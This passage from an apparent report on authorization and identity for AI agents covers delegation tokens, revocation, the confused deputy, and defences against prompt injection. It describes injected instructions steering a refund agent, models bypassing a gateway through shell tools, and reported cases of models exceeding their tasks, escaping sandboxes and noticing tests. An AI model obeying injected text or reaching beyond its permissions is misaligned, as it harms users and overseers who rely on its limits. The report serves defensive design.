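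In Prakash's tests, each handover added 340–380 bytes to the token. A token with five handovers was under 2.5 kilobytes, and the slower of two implementations checked it in 0.745 milliseconds. He also timed a task that one agent passed to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task took 2,749 milliseconds on average, of which AIP took 2.35, or 0.086%. These figures come from one laptop, and the model test had only ten runs, but they are enough to show that checking signatures won't noticeably slow an agent down.

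Prakash also made 600 attempts to misuse tokens, 100 for each of six kinds of attack, and AIP rejected them all. Plain JWTs stopped four of the six kinds, including forgery and the use of expired tokens, but not too many handovers or a handover with no stated reason. The comparison somewhat favours AIP, because AIP defines a maximum number of handovers and requires a reason, while the plain JWTs had no field for either. A company could add both fields to its JWTs and make its services check them. AIP also checks only that the reason contains some text, so an agent could write anything there.

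Prakash leaves the most important comparison, with a working OAuth server, for later. AIP should be faster because it avoids a trip to the authorization server at each handover, but that also means the server can't refuse the handover, apply a new policy or record what happened. Prakash's complaint that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain is too strong, because the standard permits nested actors, but he is right that a holder can't narrow a JWT offline.

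The protocol doesn't attest the agents either. A short-lived sub-agent can use its public key as its name, which proves that it controls the key but proves nothing about the program it runs. Like the limit in a transaction token, AIP's budget is a ceiling for each token, not a running balance.

### Waiting for a token to expire

AIP relies on tokens that last less than an hour and has no working system for revoking them. Whether that is good enough depends on what could happen before a token expires.

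In the token exchange example, the refund agent's access token is valid from 10:02 to 10:17. If the company suspends Alice's account at 10:05, a payment service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept the token for another 12 minutes. At one $50 refund a minute, the agent could still issue $600 in refunds. A one-hour token would have lasted another 57 minutes and allowed $2,850, while a five-minute token would have allowed $100.

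Shorter lifetimes mean more work for the authorization server, as they do for a SPIRE server. Replacing one-hour tokens with five-minute ones multiplies the requests by 12. The server also has to refuse renewals for Alice after 10:05, because otherwise renewed tokens would extend access past that time.

The payment service could also check with the authorization server each time it receives a token to see whether the token is still valid. Revocation then takes effect at the next request, but every refund has to wait for a response and fails if the server is down. Kasselman and colleagues also describe a notification system called the Shared Signals Framework. The authorization server could notify the payment service at 10:05 that Alice's access had ended, and the payment service would then have to stop accepting her tokens. If the message arrived in ten seconds, the company would probably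 lose one refund at most. But every service that accepts the tokens has to subscribe, and one that misses the message will keep accepting them until 10:17.

A transaction token complicates revocation because it can outlast the access token the company used to obtain it. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let the token service check for revocation before it issues a transaction token. That check can't help if the company suspends Alice a minute later, so the payment service would need the notification as well. Many companies would reasonably accept the risk when it is limited to $50 and six minutes. Relying on expiry alone is less adequate for an agent that can move a million dollars in one request.

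### Asking the user to approve

An authorization server can also require Alice's approval before it issues a token for something unusual. Suppose the refund agent finds that order 1042 cost $80 and asks to refund all of it. The server can refuse, or it can send the request to Alice's phone for approval. If she approves it, the server issues a token for the larger amount. The OpenID protocol for this is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA).

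Many agent programs ask the user to confirm an action in a dialog box. Kasselman and colleagues say this confirmation must not count as authorization by itself. The agent's own software displays the box and reports the answer, so a compromised agent could claim that Alice had clicked "yes", or show her $50 and request $500. With CIBA, the question and the answer go through the authorization server, so the agent can't forge either.

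Kasselman and colleagues note that CIBA begins with a request from the client, which doesn't map well to cases where the need for approval arises mid-task. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from ChainIT, proposes binding each approval to a hash of the exact transaction, so that changing the amount or recipient afterwards would invalidate the approval.

Frequent requests would also cause consent fatigue, and South expects people to face thousands of requests as agents multiply. If Alice handles 60 refunds a day, the company would do better to let those within the usual limits go through and send notifications only for exceptions.

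### From a sentence to a set of permissions

All these methods need exact limits, but people don't usually give agents instructions in that form. Kasselman and colleagues call the task an agent receives its "mission". They expect someone or something to translate the mission into specific permissions before the agent requests a token, but they leave the method outside their draft's scope.

In the refund example, Alice fills in a form with an order number and a maximum amount, so the limits are already explicit. She might instead write, "The customer with the cracked lamp is upset, please sort it out." To turn that into `order: 1042` and `max_refund: 50.00`, something has to find the right order and decide on a reasonable refund. A language model could do this, but it would then be setting the limits of its own authority. If it has already read a fraudster's message, it may choose the wrong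 order, and the authorization server will sign a token for that order.

The company could have the model propose the permissions and Alice confirm them before the token service signs anything. That works for a request with two fields, but it would work less well for an agent with 30 tools, because Alice would have to judge a long list of scopes with names she doesn't recognize.

Some tasks can't be translated in advance. If Alice writes, "Deal with this week's complaints about broken lamps," nobody knows which orders are involved until the agent has read the complaints. The company can give the agent access to every order from that week, which is more than it needs, or have it request a new token for each order as it finds them. Separate tokens keep each permission narrow, but the agent itself chooses which order to request next after reading each complaint. South lists this conflict between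 approving flexible agents in advance and giving them the least privilege possible as an unsolved problem.

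## Do these designs hold when the agent is manipulated or hostile?

A token for order 1042 limits what the refund agent can do, but the agent may still attempt actions the token doesn't allow. Outside text, such as a customer's complaint, can steer the model. An intruder can take control of the agent's process. Even without an outsider, the model can pursue something its operator never asked for.

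The agent may hold a valid SVID and produce valid signatures in all three cases. When outside text steers the model, the SVID still identifies the right workload, and any token still names the right user. When an intruder controls the process, a valid signature shows only that somebody could use the refund agent's key. When the model exceeds its task, the identity is still accurate, but it doesn't show the payment service whether Alice wanted the refund.

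### The confused deputy

Injected text exploits a problem that Norm Hardy described in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare ran a Fortran compiler on a shared computer, and users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the billing records were in the same directory. When one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records with debugging output.

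Nobody had stolen a password or impersonated the compiler. Hardy's explanation can be set out in four premises:

1. The compiler had authority from two sources: its own permission to write in its directory, and the permissions of the user it was serving.
2. The user supplied the name of a file, but nothing to show that they were allowed to write to it.
3. When the compiler opened the file, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write there, not whose authority it was using.
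4. The compiler had no way to state which authority it meant to use for which file.

A user could therefore make the compiler write to files that the user had no right to change, and every check would pass. A stricter check of the compiler's identity wouldn't have helped, because the operating system had already identified it correctly.

The same argument applies to the refund agent, which has its own permission to issue refunds and is also serving Alice. Suppose a fraudster with no authority over order 1043 hides an instruction in the notes on order 1042, and it leads the model to request a $400 refund on order 1043. The payment service checks the agent's SVID and signature, but nothing in the request shows that the order number came from the notes instead of from Alice. If the service checks only the agent's identity and general permissions, it will pay the refund because the request is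 correctly signed and comes from the correct workload.

The agent's problem is harder to fix than the compiler's. Tymshare's programmers could have added a check for the billing file, but developers cannot reliably make a language model ignore instructions that appear in its data, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both names a resource and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use it only for debugging output. A transaction token for order 1042 similarly limits refund permission to that order, so the payment service would reject the refund on order 1043.

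However, the token protects only the details it contains. The example token fixed the order, the maximum amount and the currency, but not the account that receives the money. If the payment service let its caller choose that account, an injected instruction could make the agent send $50 for order 1042 to the fraudster. The company could prevent that by always refunding the card used to pay for the order.

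### How often injected instructions work

The company would have less to worry about if models reliably ignored injected instructions. Some recent models do well on standard tests. AgentDojo is a public benchmark in which an agent does routine tasks while some of the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) ran AgentDojo's banking tasks on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, using 20 pairs of task and injection for each model. No attacks succeeded against either model. With spotlighting, a common defence that marks untrusted text so the model can recognize it, there were still no successful attacks on Fable 5, but two of the 20 attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded.

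Twenty trials can't show that a model is safe. Even if the trials were independent, zero successful attacks in 20 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The test also used one well-known style of attack, whereas a real attacker can keep rewriting a message. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, someone who sent 100 complaints would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

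Fable 5 also completed none of its assigned tasks when injections were present, although it completed all of them in the clean test. An agent that behaved this way wouldn't send money to a fraudster, but a fraudster could still stop it from issuing legitimate refunds.

Older and smaller models do much worse. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* hid an instruction in a student's advising notes and tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Without added defences, the models resisted the instruction in 51% of trials. Two never resisted, and another resisted 93% of the time. These figures shouldn't be used to estimate the risk with a current leading model, but they matter to companies that still run small, cheap models.

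The length of the text an agent reads may also affect whether it follows a malicious instruction. Kodathala put an instruction to leak data in the middle of a harmless log and varied the log's length from about 500 to 48,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). DeepSeek V4 Pro refused the instruction in the shortest log but tried to follow it in all the longer ones. GPT-5 mini refused every time. A company that tests its agent only on short complaints could get a misleading result.

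### Authorization outside the agent's host

Kodathala's aiAuthZ leaves the decision about each action to a gateway on a separate machine. The agent has no credentials for that machine, so a manipulated agent can't rewrite the rules. If the refund agent used the gateway, Alice's request would go through these steps:

1. Alice's application signs her message with a secret key that belongs to her. The signature covers her name, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a random number.
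2. The gateway checks the signature. It rejects messages whose timestamp is more than five minutes off and random numbers it has seen before. It then records Alice as the session's active user.
3. Before each tool call, the agent sends the gateway the proposed call and the identifier of Alice's latest message.
4. The gateway checks whether someone in Alice's role may use that tool with those arguments, and allows or refuses the call.

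If a complaint contains the words "the manager has approved this", the gateway still applies Alice's permissions, because only a signed message can change the active user. The gateway also limits how often the agent can call each tool and records every decision in a log where each entry includes a hash of the one before.

The design brings back a kind of bootstrap secret, because each user's key has to reach both the user and the gateway beforehand. The gateway could use its copy to sign messages itself, so its log can't prove to a skeptical outsider that a particular user signed a message. Kodathala suggests private keys for companies that need such proof, though these require more key management and make checks slower.

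Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to misuse working agents. Each model faced each attack five times, except Qwen3 Max, which faced only four of the attacks because its provider limited requests. Kodathala counted an attempt if the model made the dangerous tool call in at least one of the five runs. Fable 5 made no such calls. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, made them in four of the eight attacks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in five. Across all the models, 44 of the 116 combinations of model and attack produced an attempt. Because one dangerous call in five runs was enough to count, the chance of such a call in any single run is lower.

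The gateway blocked all the dangerous calls. Kodathala acknowledges that this was bound to happen, because the test treated the person asking as someone other than the agent's owner, and the rules denied those tools to non-owners. The test still usefully showed that the result didn't vary with the model and that each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. A filter that looks for harmful text flagged only four of the eight attacks, because the others read like ordinary requests.

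In a more informative comparison on nine of the study's incidents, the full design blocked all nine, while rules about tool arguments alone blocked four. In the other five, an impostor asked for something the owner was allowed to do, so the gateway had to check who was asking. Kodathala wrote the simplified, rules-only version, so the result shows the value of checking the user's identity but can't be used to rank competing products.

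Checking the user's identity wouldn't stop the injected refund, because Alice did send the request and the hidden instruction takes effect under her authority. The same was true in AgentDojo, where a list of approved payees blocked the attacks instead. The gateway stopped seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut the share of tasks completed in the clean test from 100% to 80% for both models. Since one payment caused the whole drop, the clean test probably covered only about five tasks.

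The share of tasks that Gemini 3 Flash completed under attack also fell, from 60% to 40%. The gateway only made the models less useful in this test, since no attacks had succeeded without it. A list of approved payees would probably suit the refund agent better, because refunds go to existing customers, but it would hinder a purchasing agent that often pays new suppliers.

The gateway has no effect on calls that don't pass through it. When Kodathala left two agent programs' built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway. The company therefore has to disable overlapping tools and block other network routes. It can also keep credentials for outside services in a broker at the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses the gateway can't use them.

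### The Agent Trust Infrastructure simulation

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* tests a wider set of checks. Its monitor checks the agent's model, tools and system prompt, and also authenticates the caller, verifies the caller's certificate and applies rules to each database call. The simulation has eight university-like organizations, each with five agents for jobs such as admissions and financial aid. The attack tests used two of these organizations.

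The test covered 14 attacks, each with five wordings, five models and three repetitions, which gives 75 trials per attack. A panel of five models decided whether each attack had been stopped. This selection shows how unevenly the checks worked:

| Attack | Stopped with no defence | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Caller with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Substituted model | 0% | 100% |
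| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Transaction submitted a second time | 15% | 75% |
| Unauthorized change requested by another organization | 15% | 71% |
| Instruction hidden in data | 51% | 52% |
| Private data from two offices combined | 31% | 32% |

The average share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%, but this figure depends heavily on which attacks the researchers included. The share reached 100% for eight of the 14 attacks, mostly because those attacks broke a rule that ordinary code could check exactly. A test with more hidden instructions would have shown a smaller improvement. For three attacks, the researchers inferred some results from the design instead of measuring them. On the other 11, which they measured throughout, the share rose from 40% to 80%.

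The hidden instruction was for the agent to include a particular string in its answer. None of the checks could catch this, because the caller, certificate, model and system prompt were all genuine, and the agent didn't need a forbidden database call to write the string.

The rule against repeated transactions failed for a different reason. It looked for the transaction number in the text the agent wrote to the database, and some models left the number out. A payment service should take the number from the signed token rather than from anything the model writes.

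The results have other weaknesses. Four of the five judges were also models under test, though the judges agreed on 96% of their votes. Results for attacks that no check targeted varied by 10 to 25 percentage points between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

The checks didn't disrupt normal work, as the agents completed 83 of 90 ordinary tasks with them and 82 without. This is partly because the rules allowed anything resembling normal work. A request that combined private data from two offices looked the same as a legitimate one, so the monitor only flagged it for later review.

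### Tracking which data may influence which action

A rule about the final tool call can't always distinguish a value that Alice chose from one that a fraudster suggested. CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps track of where each value came from. It could handle Alice's refund like this:

1. A planning model sees only Alice's request and writes a short program: read order 1042, find out from the complaint whether the goods arrived damaged, and issue a refund of at most $50 if they did.
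2. A second model, which can't call any tools, reads the complaint and fills in the value the program needs, such as "damaged: yes".
3. Ordinary code runs the program and labels every value with its source. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the company's policy, which might require the refund account to come from the payment record and never from the complaint.

In CaMeL, the planning model finishes the program before anything reads the complaint, so an instruction hidden in the complaint can't add a step. It can still affect the values that the second model extracts. CaMeL doesn't check whether those values are true, so the program will issue the refund if a customer lies about a broken lamp, or if an injected instruction makes the second model report damage that the customer never mentioned.

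CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to its developers. The approach suits tasks whose steps are clear from the start. A task like "Deal with this week's complaints" is harder because the next step often depends on what the agent has just read. The company also has to write the policies, and overly strict ones could require approval so often that users start granting it without checking.

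Kodathala objects that CaMeL enforces its rules in the same trust domain as the agent. This is a problem if an intruder takes over the process, but much less of one if the attacker can only supply text. Nobody has compared CaMeL with a gateway on the same tasks. A company could use both, with CaMeL planning the work and the gateway checking the calls.

The completion figures below come from different models and tasks, so they show what each defence cost in its own test, not which is cheapest:

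| Defence | Normal tasks completed without it | With it | Harm it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ, with a list of payees | 100% | 80% | Wrong payments to approved payees |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | 91% | 92% | Hidden instructions that break no rule |
| CaMeL | 84% | 77% | Permitted actions based on false information |

All three also permit some harmful combinations of acceptable actions. An agent allowed to read customer records and email an approved partner could send records the partner shouldn't have, unless a rule limits which records can be emailed to that partner. CaMeL can express such a rule because it tracks the data. A gateway that checks each call separately would have to detect the records in the email.

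### When an intruder controls the process

An intruder who can run code inside the refund agent's container can obtain its SVID and private key. Any check in the same process, including CaMeL's, becomes unreliable because the intruder can skip it and call the payment service directly.

Identity still limits the damage. The payment service can refuse anything the refund agent isn't allowed to do, and the company knows which identity to cut off. Checks on other machines also continue to work. Under aiAuthZ, every tool call must refer to a recent message that a user signed, so an intruder couldn't make the agent act if nobody had recently sent it a request. But the intruder could wait for Alice's next message and then act within her permissions.

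The logs would then show the refund agent acting for Alice, which would accurately record the credentials involved but could easily mislead an investigator. An intruder with access to the log itself could do more harm. Chained hashes reveal changed entries, but Agent Trust Infrastructure's log doesn't reveal whether someone has deleted the latest ones. Kodathala advises storing the most recent hash elsewhere so that nobody can replace the whole log unnoticed.

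*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* provides little evidence about an intruder who controls the agent's process, because its "compromised agent" is one that receives hostile instructions. The software released with the paper relies on the agent's host to report which model and prompt are running. An intruder who controls the host could falsify those reports, much as one with root access can defeat SPIRE's checks.

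### When the model exceeds its task

Models have also taken unauthorized actions without an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.

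A model can take these actions without having a hostile goal. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the incidents its monitoring found were aimed at completing the user's task. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated low severity.

Anthropic has measured how often models reach outside deliberately weakened sandboxes. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks and places something helpful, such as a file or a credential, outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. The test covered more than 1,700 scenarios, and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese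 news site DoNews.

Siren also counts misaligned use, in which a model uses an outside resource without a reasonable basis for thinking it is allowed to. According to 杨, the rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. The newer models' rates are far lower than the share of cases in which they reached outside, because that share includes attempts in which they misused nothing. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is more widely available and has stronger safeguards against misuse.

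The improvement is large, but Anthropic hasn't fully determined its cause. Part of it could come from models recognizing that they are being tested. In a separate set of Anthropic's audits, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication of how this changes the model's behaviour, as cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The scenarios are also deliberately tempting, so the rates don't predict how often an ordinary refund agent would misbehave.

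O’Rahilly and Kaviani report that simple measures at deployment reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. One was a system prompt that described the sandbox, stated its limits and told the model to stop and report when it lacked permission. 杨 reports that misaligned use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5 when that prompt was combined with a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on commands. A company should probably use all three, but it still needs to repair the sandbox because the prompt works only if the model follows it.

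Workload identity helps indirectly. If developers leave static keys in files, an agent trying to finish its task may find and use one. An agent has less to misuse if it can reach only its own short-lived credentials.

### Are agents ordinary workloads?

The AIMS draft treats agents as workloads. The people who wrote it told the IETF's working group in June that "AI is software - we are not starting from scratch", according to the minutes by Stride and Richer. In their view, OAuth already handles delegated authority, and specific gaps need small additions to existing standards. They leave the choice of policy to each company.

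*AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources, rejects this approach. It argues that agent identity needs a new design from first principles, and defines identity as a continuing relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what people observe it doing. An agent can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that verifies what the agent is can't guarantee what it will do. The survey says current technology can't verify an agent's intent or establish who is accountable when one agent delegates to another, which then delegates again. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* takes a middle position. It reuses existing cryptography and token formats, but also requires the receiving organization to check the model and system prompt.

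The unpredictability of agents is a weaker objection than it first appears. Predictable programs can misuse their authority too, as Hardy's compiler did, and a certificate has never guaranteed that a web server would behave well. AIMS rightly separates which program is calling from what it should be allowed to do. But developers can't review a model's possible responses as they would review a compiler's code, so agents need stricter limits outside the program.

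No credential can prove intent in the sense of what a model is trying to achieve, but a service can check whether an action fits a task that Alice recorded and signed. Proof of delegation is more realistic than proof of intent, and the main obstacle is that companies lack common rules for recording long chains of delegation. Evidence of behaviour is also useful, but it accumulates while the agent works, so it fits better in a monitoring system than in a certificate issued at startup.

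The workload approach works less well for agents that a company rents. In a June review of the AIMS draft, which Bu quotes in full, Yaron Sheffer said the draft's model suits organizations that build, run and attest their own software. If example.org rented a refund agent from a supplier, it might not be able to inspect the agent, issue its credentials or decide when to replace it. Agent Trust Infrastructure would have the supplier sign a list of the approved model, tools and prompt, but example.org would still rely on the supplier's machine to report accurately what was running.

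Sheffer also disagreed with leaving all policy to individual companies, because organizations whose agents work together may need a common way to express their rules. He suggested using workload identity alone for simple calls within one trust domain and adding OAuth only when a service needs to know whom the agent is acting for. The refund agent's nightly check for failed refunds could use just its SVID, while Alice's request would also need an OAuth token.

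Sheffer also asked that AIMS specify how long a retired agent's name should remain on record, and where. The company can stop renewing an agent's credentials in a minute, but an investigator may need to know a year later what the name `refund-agent` referred to on the day of a bad refund. For an agent, that record would be of little use unless it also included the model, the system prompt and the tools.
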